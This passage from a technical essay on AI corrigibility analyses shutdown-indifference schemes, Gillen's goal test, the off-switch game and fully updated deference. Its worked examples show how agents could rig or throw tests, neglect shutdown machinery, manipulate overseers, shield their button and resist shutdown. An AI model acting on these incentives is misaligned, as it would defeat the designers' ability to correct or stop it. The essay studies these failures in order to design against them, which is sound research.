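The penalty inside f cancels the first term, leaving the bonus, which equals the agent's expected utility without a press. The two branches therefore have the same value, and their weighted average does not depend on the probability of a press. The agent will not give up any U_N merely to change that probability.

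If V = 10 and s = 4 in the test, the compensation term is 6 and a fail is worth 10. Suppose rigging the test lowered the value of a pass under g by 1. A pass would then be worth 9, the compensation term would shrink to 5, and a fail would also be worth 9, so rigging would lose the agent 1. Throwing the test would lose it 1 for the same reason. Even an agent that makes sure of failing can no longer ignore this loss, because it lowers the value of both branches.

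The method also avoids Thornley's argument about the plans A and A+, which relied on shutdown having a single fixed place in the agent's ranking. A compensated agent values shutdown at 10 on a morning when it could only have made instant coffee and at 18 on a morning when it could have brewed fresh, and it gains nothing by tampering on either morning. Carey's warning about exactly indifferent agents still applies if tampering has no downside for the agent.

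Theorem 5 states that, until it observes the button, the agent acts exactly like a maximizer of U_N that believes the button will stay unpressed. With a conditional goal, the agent therefore acts before the verdict as if it could not fail, and everything it does in that time serves g as written, including any loopholes. If the test takes two minutes and the coffee is due in five, the agent has reason to start calling the neighbours straight away.

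### Keeping the two sides equal

The balance holds only while the compensation term matches what the agent currently expects. Suppose an error of e leaves a fail worth V + e. By the earlier calculation, throwing the test then gains the agent

d × e − c

If the error goes the other way and a fail is worth V − e, the agent gains the same amount by rigging the test. With d = 0.3, an error of 0.5 makes tampering worthwhile whenever the agent gives up less than 0.15 in value to do it. Delays also cause errors. If the software updates the term once an hour and V jumps between updates, the agent is in the same position for the rest of that hour as it would be with a fixed shutdown value.

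A simulation in Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* shows how closely the payoffs have to match. An agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for every petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production. After that, petrol cars lose it money and it builds electric ones. In each period it can build ten cars, or build nine and use the remaining effort to lobby people to press the button earlier or later. If an electric car built after the press also earns 2, the agent never lobbies. If it earns 1.5, the agent spends five periods lobbying for a later press, and if it earns 2.5, the agent spends two periods lobbying for an earlier one.

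The factory's designers could not find the right compensation by having people choose it when the button is pressed, because the agent would lobby over that choice too. Holtman credits Armstrong with the insight that the agent can calculate the amount itself at that point.

Another reason to let the agent calculate the compensation is that its model of the world may be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, stress that designers must then compute all such corrections in the agent's model. Suppose the agent thinks a plan is worth 12 and the designers know it is worth 9. If they set the value of a fail at 9, the agent expects to gain 3 from every fail it turns into a pass, so it will rig the test. To prevent this, they must set the value at 12, even though they know that figure is wrong. This makes the compensation difficult for outsiders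 to audit, since a term that looks mistaken to them may be the one that stops the agent from rigging the test.

Armstrong had two reasons for wanting X to be a quantum measurement, or at least a coin toss in a chaotic environment, and both cause trouble for a goal test. First, the probability of such an event stays constant. Second, the correction uses the expected utility both if X happens and if it doesn't, and if the AI works out beforehand that one case is impossible, the calculation for that case divides zero by zero. The result of Gillen's test is uncertain only because the agent has not yet done the computation, and a capable agent might predict it from a quick look at g. It would then be certain of a pass, and the expected value of shutting down after a fail, which the compensation term needs, would be undefined.

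Armstrong proves that if X is truly random, an AI can also balance whole groups of histories at once and refine the balance later, when it learns to tell the histories apart, without making its earlier calculations wrong. The proof relies on X being independent of everything that came before it, so that exploding and surviving worlds contain the same mixture of good and bad histories. A test result is not independent in this way, since a test is only useful if its result depends on the facts.

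### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues show how an agent can exploit that dependence. In their example, a coin is about to land, and U_N assigns 10 utils (units of utility) to heads and 0 to tails. The agent can either watch or build a tiny mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin comes up tails.

If the agent only watches, the button stays unpressed whichever way the coin lands, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected U_N given an unpressed button is then 10, and because of the bonus the agent also gets 10 in expectation when the arm presses the button. The agent therefore builds the arm. Tails is as likely as before, but the agent is now compensated for tails as though the coin had landed heads.

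Theorem 4 does not rule this out, because it shows only that the agent won't give anything up merely to make a press more or less likely. The arm changes which worlds contain a press, which changes the average over the worlds without one.

Suppose that pursuing g is worth V = 10 in half of the worlds the agent might be in and V = 2 in the other half. If the designers fix the shutdown value at the average, s = 6, and the test result is independent of which kind of world it is, the agent expects 6. If the agent arranges to pass in the good worlds and fail in the bad ones, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. A fixed shutdown value therefore already rewards managing the news, because the agent gets 6 from shutdown in worlds where pursuing g would give it only 2. Compensation increases the reward. A fail is then worth the average value of pursuing g in the worlds where the agent passes, which is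 10 under the same strategy, so the agent's expected utility rises from 6 to 10.

With the fixed value, a fail is at least never worth more than s, but compensation has no such limit. Suppose the agent can enter a gamble that yields 1,000 with a probability of one in a thousand and nothing otherwise. Its honest value is 1, but if the agent makes sure that it fails the test whenever it loses, the value becomes 1,000. Soares and colleagues expect such an agent to take wild gambles and bring about its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

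Their worry that an agent might do harm to get itself shut down applies here too, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might commit in advance to doing such harm after every disappointment. If it foresees that its programmers would shut it down after what it regards as a great success, it has the opposite incentive, to avoid shutdown, and so has reason to change the programmers.

The second case is close to the situation a goal test is meant for. A loophole that raises V is good by the standard of g. Suppose g is equally likely to be sound, with V = 10, or to have a loophole, with V = 18. An accurate test passes only the sound goal, so a compensated agent expects 10 from it. The agent expects the average, 14, from a test whose result is unrelated to loopholes, and 18 from a test that passes the faulty goal and fails the sound one. It would therefore give up as much as 4 to make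 an accurate test uninformative and as much as 8 to reverse its results. It can do this without knowing in advance whether g has a loophole if it has some counterpart to the mechanical arm, such as a routine that loosens the held-back requirements whenever the tested planner returns a plan with an unusually high score, and tightens them otherwise.

The phrase "managing the news" comes from a dispute in philosophy over how to choose under uncertainty. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow contrasts causal decision theory, under which people should improve the world they are in, with evidential decision theory, under which they should give themselves good news about it. Causal theorists object that the evidential rule favours acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse. Soares and colleagues see a similarity to their agent, which treats a commitment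 to press the button after bad luck as though it prevented the bad luck. The compensation term encourages this because it uses an ordinary conditional expectation, the average over the worlds in which the button happens to stay unpressed.

### An agent that lets the test decay

Soares and colleagues had a further concern, which they thought was harder to fix. They imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and will write the control software for its heavy machinery. The agent could make the machines halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button, but this would take a little time and computation. By Theorem 6, it won't do so, because it prefers any action that is even slightly better under U_N, however much worse that action is under U_S.

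The following numbers show why. Suppose careful software leaves the agent with an expected U_N of 10 and an expected U_S of 0. Careless software saves a little work, for a U_N of 10.01, but the machines would run on after a shutdown, for a U_S of −1,000. The compensation terms are:

- careful: 10 − 0 = 10
- careless: 10.01 − (−1,000) = 1,010.01

After a button press, the careful agent expects 0 + 10 = 10 and the careless one expects −1,000 + 1,010.01 = 10.01. The agent regards itself as fully compensated for the damage, so it chooses to be careless for the extra 0.01. The compensation term makes the agent indifferent to whether it shuts down properly, as well as to whether it shuts down at all. Armstrong notes that an indifferent AI may likewise dismantle the button itself if it needs the raw materials. He also notes that his agent will sacrifice anything it may come to value after the switch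 for a tiny gain in what it values now, and that indifference requires this.

Gillen's test is more vulnerable to this kind of neglect than a button is, because the agent runs the test itself. A good test requires a full run of the tested planner, an up-to-date world model and an honest check of every held-back requirement. These all use computation that could go towards g, and a compensated agent would not sacrifice anything under g to do the test well. It has no reason to run the test at all if the rules let it proceed without a result, and otherwise it has reason to run the version that uses the least computation. Such a version is likely to err towards passing, because a planner that searches for a second instead of an hour will probably return an ordinary plan and miss the loophole. An agent with no wish to rig the test could therefore produce much the same result as one that rigs it.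 It would also include the test in a successor only if doing so took nothing away from g.

Soares and colleagues warn that telling the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else would also be unsafe, since it might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. They want the agent to maximize U_N until someone presses the shutdown button and also to look after the shutdown mechanism. They find that these two aims conflict, and they leave open how much of its resources the agent should devote to the mechanism.

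Accounts differ on whether every form of indifference has this flaw. Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, write that Armstrong's version avoids it but still makes agents act as if they held false beliefs and take bad gambles. Armstrong's paper from the same workshop lists the neglect of the updating machinery as an issue that a small tweak may resolve. Holtman claims to have resolved it with a safety layer that gives the agent an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. He proves that the layer works in a large set of universes that contain no hostile forces strong enough to break it. The second version of his paper also cites his later work, which describes an agent that meets all of the Soares group's requirements but is still less open to correction than people would ideally like.

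### Corrective rewards and their stability

Armstrong and O'Rourke treat compensation as one of several tools for managing an agent's rewards. Their example is a robot at a concert venue. Early in the evening, it gives wristbands at the entrance to people it judges old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the people who arrive are old enough, and appearance correctly indicates whether someone is old enough two times out of three. Staff check one person in a hundred, and the robot loses a point for each mistake they find.

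A robot expects about 0.50 points per person over the evening if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough. It expects 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, because it then sells nearly twice as many drinks and rarely gets caught. The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband, which rigs the condition on which its later reward depends.

Armstrong and O'Rourke want what they call a seamless transition, in which the agent works entirely for a reward R until some moment and entirely for another reward, R′, afterwards, without preparing for the change. They add a one-off corrective reward just after the change:

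C = (the most R it could still have earned) − (the R′ it now expects to earn)

In the example, R is the reward for handing out wristbands correctly and R′ is the reward for serving drinks. The subtraction cancels what the robot would gain at the bar from extra wristbands, so the robot goes back to judging people by their looks. Later, it still serves whoever has a wristband.

They then point out that this arrangement isn't stable, because an agent that deleted C would neither gain nor lose any expected reward. The agent's total is R′ plus C, and in expectation the R′ it earns cancels the R′ that C subtracts, leaving only the most R it could have earned. Before the change, the agent is therefore indifferent to how its later pursuit of R′ will go. It has no reason to remove the correction, but also no reason to preserve it if a rewrite of its code would happen to drop it. Armstrong raised a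 similar worry in his 2010 paper about AIs that redesign themselves. He thought that an indifferent AI would normally give itself another indifferent utility function, but cautioned that nothing guarantees this.

The repair that Armstrong and O'Rourke propose is to subtract slightly less. For a small number ε, the corrective reward takes away only (1 − ε) times the expected R′, so the agent's total becomes

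(the most R it could still have earned) + ε × (the R′ it now expects to earn)

and it keeps a small stake in what happens after the change. They expect it to behave otherwise as before, though they offer this as likely and do not prove it.

In their example the change comes at a fixed time, but an agent can influence a test result, so the stake also gives it a reason to fail. Suppose a proper shutdown scores 10 and a botched one scores 0, with ε = 0.01. An agent with an even chance of failing would now give up as much as 0.05 to keep its shutdown working. But a fail is now also worth 0.1 more than a pass, so shifting the probability by d = 0.3 towards a fail gains the agent 0.03. Designers could remove this incentive by subtracting a fixed 0.1 from the shutdown branch, so that a proper shutdown is worth the same as a pass and a botched one is worth less. That would repair part of the neglect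 with little downside. The agent would look after its ability to shut down, but it would have no stake in the accuracy of the result, because R′ scores only the shutdown, not whether g had a loophole.

### Compensation by counterfactual

Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might stop the agent from managing the news. The bonus would be what the agent would have achieved in this same world if something had intervened to keep the button unpressed, rather than the average over worlds in which the button happens to stay unpressed. In the coin example, a press after tails then gives the agent the value of tails, which is zero, so the agent expects 5 with or without the arm.

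The same change removes the incentive to invert a goal test. The table shows the agent's expected utility under each arrangement in the earlier case, where g is equally likely to be sound (V = 10) or to have a loophole (V = 18).

| Which goals pass the test | Fixed s = 14 | Compensation by average | Compensation by counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sound ones | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| Sound and faulty ones equally often | 14 | 14 | 14 |
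| Only faulty ones | 16 | 18 | 14 |

The last column also shows that, although the repair stops the agent from preferring a wrong result, the agent still values an accurate test no more than a random one, so it would test less carefully to save computation. The repair also doesn't make it easier to keep passing and failing equal in value. The software now has to estimate what the agent would achieve with a faulty goal after an override that never happens, and an error in that estimate restores the incentive to tamper, just as before.

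*Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* presents another attempt to stop good and bad worlds from being averaged together. Its method balances outcomes separately by utility because, according to the paper, it is unclear which facts, such as the result of a lottery, to condition on.

*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a version of the counterfactual design that also gives shutdown some weight. A hidden die roll determines whether an invisible mechanism interferes with the button. The mechanism almost always does nothing, but very rarely it holds the button up, and equally rarely it pushes the button down. The agent cares only about these rare cases, valuing its ordinary goal when the mechanism holds the button up and shutdown when the mechanism pushes it down. Pushing or guarding the button has no effect in any world the agent cares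 about, so it has no reason to do either. Because it can't see the die, when the time comes to act it pursues its ordinary goal if the button is up and shuts down if the button is down.

This agent should want machinery that halts when the button is pressed, because it cares about some worlds where that happens. The equivalent in a goal test is an agent that takes care to shut down after a fail. But the only fails it cares about come from the hidden mechanism, not from loopholes, so it still has no reason to make sure that loopholes cause fails.

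The design has two other faults. First, the agent acts as though the button's position had nothing to do with whether anyone is pushing it, so somebody with ordinary beliefs could offer it bets that it would accept and almost always lose. Second, and more dangerously, the agent cares about some worlds in which people push the button, find that it won't go down, and turn to other means such as bombs. To protect its goal in those worlds, it prefers to prevent that resistance in advance, for instance by manipulating people psychologically. A tested agent of this type would leave the test alone, but it would work against every safeguard behind the test, in case its faulty goal passed and the designers noticed.

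*Stop button towards a causal solution* discusses a later design in the same spirit and includes a similar objection. In the scenario it describes, people come to want the AI switched off for ordinary reasons, and the AI locks the doors that lead to its button and puts heavy shielding around it. The AI disregards what these people want because it cares only about cases in which an outside intervention has made people want to press the button.

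## Why an agent might want an honest test result

Designers add a compensation term so that the agent stops caring how the test comes out, but Gillen would let it care. In the comments on *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, he compares the agent to a patient taking a medical test. The patient hopes for a negative result but doesn't tamper with the test to get one, because they need the true result to know what to do afterwards, and a false negative would leave them untreated if they were sick.

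An agent might want an honest test result for the same reason that a patient who cares about their health wants an accurate one. Someone who needs a negative result to board a flight has a reason to falsify it, because the airline looks only at the certificate. To make an agent like the first patient, designers have to make its utility depend on whether h is true, where h is the statement that the goal g is correctly specified, rather than on the test result.

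### What the true result is worth

Suppose the agent thinks h is true with probability P(h) = 0.7. It gets V = 10 for pursuing g if h is true, s for shutting down if h is false, and 0 otherwise.

Let s = 4. An agent that runs an accurate test and acts on the result always ends up on the right branch, so it expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. If the test is useless, the agent has to choose without knowing whether g is correct. Pursuing g then gives it 0.7 × 10 = 7 and shutting down gives it 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so it pursues g. Spoiling the test would therefore lower its expected value by 8.2 − 7 = 1.2.

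Now let s = 16, so that the agent values a justified shutdown more than success. An accurate test is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 16 = 11.8. Without one, pursuing g still gives 7 and shutting down gives 4.8, so the agent again expects 7. Spoiling the test would now reduce the agent's expected value from 11.8 to 7, a loss of 4.8.

In general, the agent collects both P(h)V and P(not-h)s with an accurate test, but only the larger of the two with a useless one. The difference is the smaller:

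P(h)V + P(not-h)s − max(P(h)V, P(not-h)s) = min(P(h)V, P(not-h)s)

An agent never gains by spoiling the test as long as V and s are each at least as high as the value of a mismatch, whichever is higher. Even with s = 1,000, an agent that spoiled the test would fall from 307 to 300.

The formula gives the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do by learning a fact before it acts. I. J. Good proved a general result about it in 1967, which Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out while examining when an AI would let people switch it off. Write E for each thing the agent might learn and a for each action open to it. Then

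Σ P(E) × max EU(a | E) ≥ max EU(a)

An agent that learns which E is true before picking the best action can't expect to do worse than if it picked an action straight away, because it could always take the action it would have taken anyway.

Good's proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain to revise its probabilities correctly when it learns something. It also assumes that learning changes only the agent's beliefs, not its options or its utility function.

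The value of zero for a mismatch is only a convenient baseline. If pursuing a faulty g were worth m to the agent, s − m would replace s in the formula. The designers therefore need s to be higher than m, or the agent would keep pursuing g even if it knew that g was faulty. This requirement compares two actions in the same world, where h is false, whereas the balancing approach had to match V with s, which compares a world where h is true with one where it is false.

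### Rewarding the fact and rewarding the reading

Suppose instead that the agent gets 10 for pursuing g after a pass and s for shutting down after a fail, whether or not h is true. An accurate test passes 70% of the time, so an honest test is still worth 8.2 when s = 4 and 11.8 when s = 16. But the agent can now get 10 for certain by rigging the test when s = 4, and 16 for certain by throwing it when s = 16.

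| Agent's utility depends on | s | Honest test | Rigged test | Thrown test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the fact, h | 4 | 8.2 | 7 | 1.2 |
| the reading | 4 | 8.2 | 10 | 4 |
| the fact, h | 16 | 11.8 | 7 | 4.8 |
| the reading | 16 | 11.8 | 10 | 16 |

The table assumes that the agent pursues g after any pass and shuts down after any fail, however the result came about. An agent that cares about h could instead throw the test, ignore the result and pursue g, but its payoff of 7 would still be lower than the payoff from testing honestly.

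The two agents differ in how they value the worlds that tampering affects. Suppose shutting down is worth s = 4. Rigging makes no difference in the seven worlds out of ten where g is sound, because the test would have passed anyway. In the other three, the agent pursues a faulty g instead of shutting down. An agent rewarded for a passing result gets 10 there instead of 4, while one rewarded for g being sound gets 0 instead of 4. If the agent only weakens the test, so that half of faulty goals pass, the first kind of agent gains an expected 0.3 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.9 and the second loses an expected 0.3 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.6.

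An agent rewarded for the fact therefore doesn't need the safe band that protected a fixed shutdown value. It leaves the test alone even if tampering carries no penalty. If a lottery win raises V from 10 to 18, rigging the test still leaves the agent 1.2 worse off. A loophole that lets it score very highly on g gives it no reason to tamper either, because g counts for nothing in worlds where h is false.

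Good's theorem doesn't show that an agent will want an honest test result when that result determines its payoff. The theorem assumes that learning doesn't change the agent's utility function, but for an agent rewarded for the result, a pass is valuable in itself.

A conditional goal that depends on h also gives the agent a reason to test carefully, which a compensated agent lacks. Suppose a version of the tested planner uses fewer resources but misses half of all loopholes. An agent whose goal depends on h would lose 0.6 by using this version, so it would use the full one unless the extra resources were worth more than 0.6 to it.

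Gillen replied to Byrnes that another benefit of the scheme is reflective stability, meaning that an agent able to rewrite itself would keep the goal. In the example, this holds before the test. If the agent with s = 4 deleted its shutdown branch, it would pursue g regardless and fall from 8.2 to 7. Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward gave an agent no such reason to preserve it.

Armstrong points out that learning values differs from learning facts, because an agent learning new values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to learn. The conditional goal avoids this difficulty by turning a question about values into a question about a fact. The agent wants "g if h, else shutdown" both before and after the test, and learns from the test only which half applies.

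However, the two kinds of agent are hard to tell apart. If the test is accurate and nobody can tamper with it, the reading always matches the fact, so both agents get the same payoffs and behave alike. Under those conditions, training that rewards an agent for working after a pass and stopping after a fail could produce either kind. The difference appears only once the agent can tamper with the test.

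### Thornley's objections

Thornley's first objection concerned the agent's beliefs. Gillen wanted the agent to treat h as a settled fact, and Thornley took this to mean that the agent would believe it couldn't influence whether its plan passed. But a capable agent's other beliefs would imply that it could. Thornley saw three possible results, all bad: the agent's beliefs might be inconsistent, it might conclude that it could influence the result after all, or it might come to believe something false about how the world works.

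Gillen replied that this was a misinterpretation. The agent's beliefs are all true, and it knows that it could manipulate the test, but it doesn't want to because of how its goal is structured. In the example, it can know that rigging the test would raise the probability of a pass from 0.7 to 1 but leave the probability of h at 0.7. Only the probability of h affects what it expects to get from pursuing g.

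This answers the objection as long as the agent's world model distinguishes h from the test passing. If the designers defined h as "the test passed", an agent with accurate beliefs would conclude that it could make h true. The designers could then stop it from rigging the test only by giving it a false belief, which is what Thornley warned about.

Thornley then asked what the conditional goal looks like as a set of preferences over outcomes, and suspected, because of his argument about the plans A and A+, that the preferences might have to be incomplete. Gillen's answer was to keep h in the description of the outcomes. With fresh coffee worth 18 and instant coffee worth 10, the preferences are then easy to write down:

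- fresh coffee, h true: 18
- instant coffee, h true: 10
- shutdown, h false: 4
- either kind of coffee with h false, or shutdown with h true: 0

This ranking is complete and transitive. It gives shutdown two places, whereas Thornley's argument gave it one. He worried that an agent that prefers A+ to shutdown would try to make A+ pass. Here, rigging the test would replace "shutdown, h false", worth 4, with "fresh coffee, h false", worth 0. The agent could get the 18 only if it could change h itself. If the designers leave h out, shutdown has only one place and Thornley's argument applies again.

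The First Theorem in Thornley's paper on the shutdown problem doesn't rule out such an agent, because it covers only situations in which manipulation changes the probability of an event but not what follows from it. Rigging the test makes a pass more likely but also less valuable to the agent. With V = 10, an honest pass is worth 10, because h is then certainly true. A rigged pass is worth only 7, because there is a 30% chance that the agent is pursuing a faulty goal.

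The usual mathematics of choice can hide this possibility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, note that Leonard Savage's derivation of expected utility assumes state independence, meaning that how much someone likes an outcome doesn't depend on which state of the world is actual. They drop this assumption because they want a machine to learn preferences directly from people's choices. A conditional goal violates state independence unless the outcome includes h.

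Thornley's third objection was to the medical comparison. He doesn't tamper with his own medical tests because true information helps him achieve his goals. He argued that true information about whether a plan passes would help the agent only if the agent's goal were to do what people really want, and nobody can assume that, given how hard alignment is. Gillen replied that he had designed the conditional goal so that information about h would be useful to the agent even if g is badly specified.

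Gillen's earlier example about swans shows why the agent doesn't have to share human aims. An agent whose goal depends on the colour of swans has a reason to look at them even if it doesn't care about swans. Similarly, an agent might not care whether people like their coffee made quietly and still want to know whether the plan made for g satisfies the held-back requirements. It can also hope for a pass, as the patient hopes for a negative result. After a fail, it would rather have been in the world where the plan passed, but in its actual world shutdown is worth 4 and carrying on is worth 0.

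So Gillen has the stronger argument about what such an agent would do. Thornley's remark about alignment is harder to dismiss if it is about whether anyone could build such an agent. In the Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Yudkowsky gives an example with the same structure as Gillen's, an AI told to "maximize staples if snow is purple, else paperclips". In principle, the AI would see that snow is white and make paperclips, but Yudkowsky says that nobody knows how to tell an AI this at all. Gillen concedes much of the point by restricting himself to AIs whose inner workings engineers understand well, and he adds that specifying this type of belief in an advanced AI's world model could be very difficult.

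### When the agent can do without the test

An agent that values the truth about h will still give up only a limited amount to learn it. Suppose P(h) = 0.9, V = 10 and s = 1. Running an accurate test has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, and pursuing g without one has an expected value of 9, so the test is worth 0.1 to the agent. If the agent values the time or computation the test requires at more than 0.1, it will skip the test and, in one case out of ten, pursue a faulty goal.

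Gillen's test includes a complete second planning run, which probably takes a lot of time or compute, and the agent has only five minutes to deliver the coffee. The agent also measures the harm of skipping the test by its own utilities, not by what a faulty goal would do to people. If the plan with the neighbours would cause a disaster, the test is worth more to the agent only if s is correspondingly high.

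With V = 10 and s = 4, the value of the test depends on how confident the agent is:

| P(h) | Value of an accurate test | What the agent does without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | shuts down |
| 0.5 | 2 | pursues g |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | pursues g |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | pursues g |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | pursues g |

The value of an honest test result is highest at P(h) = 4/14 (about 0.29), where the agent is undecided between the two branches. Designers might therefore want to make the agent less confident in g than the evidence warrants. But if the test isn't available, an agent with P(h) below that level will shut down without doing any work, even if its goal is sound.

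Errors in the test also reduce its value. Suppose the test gives the wrong result with probability ε, whether or not g is sound. An agent that always obeys the test then has an expected payoff (1 − ε) times what it would be with an accurate test. With P(h) = 0.7 and s = 4, obeying the test is better than ignoring it only if ε is below about 15%. With P(h) = 0.9 and s = 1, ε must be below about 1.1%.

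Above those limits, the agent still has no reason to rig the test, but it will disregard a fail. If P(h) = 0.7, s = 4 and ε = 20%, a fail lowers the probability of h only to about 0.37. Pursuing g is then worth 3.7 and shutting down about 2.5, so the agent keeps pursuing g, which for the designers is hardly better than a rigged test.

An agent may also have good reason to refuse even free information if it thinks it might update its beliefs wrongly. Neth argues that advanced AIs will probably see some chance of this, because exact updating takes an impractical amount of computation and many things can go wrong in a physical machine. In the example, an agent that thought it had a 20% chance of misinterpreting the result and taking the wrong branch would expect 0.8 × 8.2 = 6.56 from looking, so it would do better to pursue g for 7 without looking. Neth adds that agents that give special weight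 to the worst case, or that don't assign precise probabilities, may also avoid information.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a well-known model of shutdown, relies on the same incentive, but the information comes from a person. A robot is considering an action that would give a human some utility U, which might be negative. The robot wants to maximize the human's utility but doesn't know U. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, for a utility of 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

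A rational human allows the action only if U is at least 0. By waiting, the robot therefore gets U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Compared with its best alternative, waiting gains it

min(E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0))

Neth illustrates this with an example from Russell. An assistant called Rob might book Alice an expensive hotel. As far as Rob knows, the booking is equally likely to have any utility for her between −40 and 60, so booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks, Alice will accept with probability 0.6, and the booking will then be worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18. That is 18 more than not booking and 8 more than booking without asking, since asking avoids an average loss of 20 with probability 0.4. Asking therefore gains Rob the smaller amount, 8, over his best alternative.

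Gillen's test fits the same formula if U is the value of pursuing g minus the value of shutting down in the same world. With V = 10 and s = 4, U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −4 with probability 0.3. The gain from an honest test is the smaller of 0.7 × 10 = 7 and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so it is 1.2, as before.

The human's decision is valuable to the robot only because it depends on U. If lightning decided whether the robot switched off, waiting would never be better than the better of its other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to the indifference results of Soares and colleagues, where the most that designers can hope for is a robot that is indifferent to being switched off. A goal test whose result had nothing to do with loopholes would likewise leave an agent indifferent at best.

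The schemes differ in two ways. The robot in the off-switch game has to want what is best for the human, which Thornley said nobody could assume, whereas Gillen's agent needs only a goal that refers to h. The robot also depends on the human's judgement, while Gillen's agent sees the result for itself. This removes a complication that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes, in which the human and the AI each have private information. If the AI sees only a garbled version of what the human sees, it can always defer, but in other cases giving the human more information can make the AI defer less.

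### How the incentive fades

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot's incentive to wait disappears as it becomes more certain. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the gain from waiting as

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot learns more, σ² shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term. If the human still sometimes overrules the robot by mistake, the second term remains and the robot does better to bypass the human. The paper's example is that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

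In Neth's version, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, with U anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer misrepresents her wishes more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. Neth stresses that this is compatible with Good's theorem, because a robot that defers, unlike one that only learns, gives up the option of hearing "no" and booking anyway. Gillen's agent only learns, so it can read a fail from an unreliable test and carry on.

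Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a version of the game where the robot learns the human's utilities from the human's stated preferences. If the human is perfectly rational, the robot always stays under supervision. If the human makes mistakes, the robot stays only if it represents its uncertainty about what the human wants, although this uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will stay.

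Designers could strengthen the robot's incentive to wait by making it more uncertain, but that makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss from added uncertainty is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

They also point out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their model. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) takes this to mean that deference depends on where else the information is available, and notes that the whole result no longer holds if the AI treats its goal as settled.

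The Arbital encyclopedia entry *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Suppose an AI thinks that one of three utility functions is its true target and starts optimizing the first. It sees its programmers walk towards the shutdown button and concludes that the first was wrong. It might let them shut it down, because they know which of the other two is right and it doesn't. But it would do better to avoid shutdown, study people until it knows the answer, and optimize that target itself. If it can foresee this, it has reason to resist shutdown from the start. According to Arbital, the problem first came up in the analysis of "historical-fact shutdown", another proposed alternative to utility indifference.

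Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell said that the AI should never become absolutely certain of something false, and that while it is unsure it will act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring well before it is certain, when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth collecting. Gillen's agent skips a test worth 0.1 for the same reason. The blog's author thought the dispute depended on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that could no longer be corrected.

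The objection affects Gillen's agent differently, because it wants shutdown for its own sake when h is false. The AI in Arbital's example accepts shutdown only because people know something that it doesn't, so it stops accepting shutdown once it knows everything they know. Gillen's agent will still shut down if h is false, even after learning everything about h, so full knowledge is harmless here if h means what the designers intended.

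h may be wrong in the same way as g. If the held-back requirements miss a loophole, g passes the test and the agent becomes certain that g is sound. A further check is then worth nothing to the agent, since min(P(h)V, P(not-h)s) is zero when P(h) = 1. If the designers notice the neighbours filling the house and come to switch the agent off, its conditional goal gives it no reason to let them.

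## Conditions the agent can influence and conditions it cannot

An agent whose payoff depends on h has no reason to rig the test, as long as rigging leaves h unchanged. In *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, Gillen therefore wants the agent to treat h like a logical fact, or like a fact about a past that it can't influence. He thinks this is natural to build into a world model, because many facts are about the past and agents collect information about them all the time. But his h depends on what would happen if the tested planner ran "right now", and an agent can influence the present in many ways.

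*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines precisely what it means for an agent to influence such a condition. The paper studies agents that learn what to want while acting on it. A reward function scores everything that might happen to the agent, and a learning process gives each candidate reward function a probability based on the agent's complete history of actions and observations. Gillen's scheme fits this description if the candidates are g and shutdown and the test decides between them.

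### Asking a parent for career advice

In the main example, a child choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. Whether the child can influence the result depends on which answers it thinks the parents might give.

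Suppose first that the parents agree, and are equally likely to say banker or doctor. Asking either one tells the child which kind of family it lives in. This process is *uninfluenceable*, which means that the probabilities have the form

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

where R is a reward function, μ is a possible environment and the sum runs over all environments. The environment alone determines how likely each reward function is to be the right one. The agent's actions affect only what it finds out about the environment.

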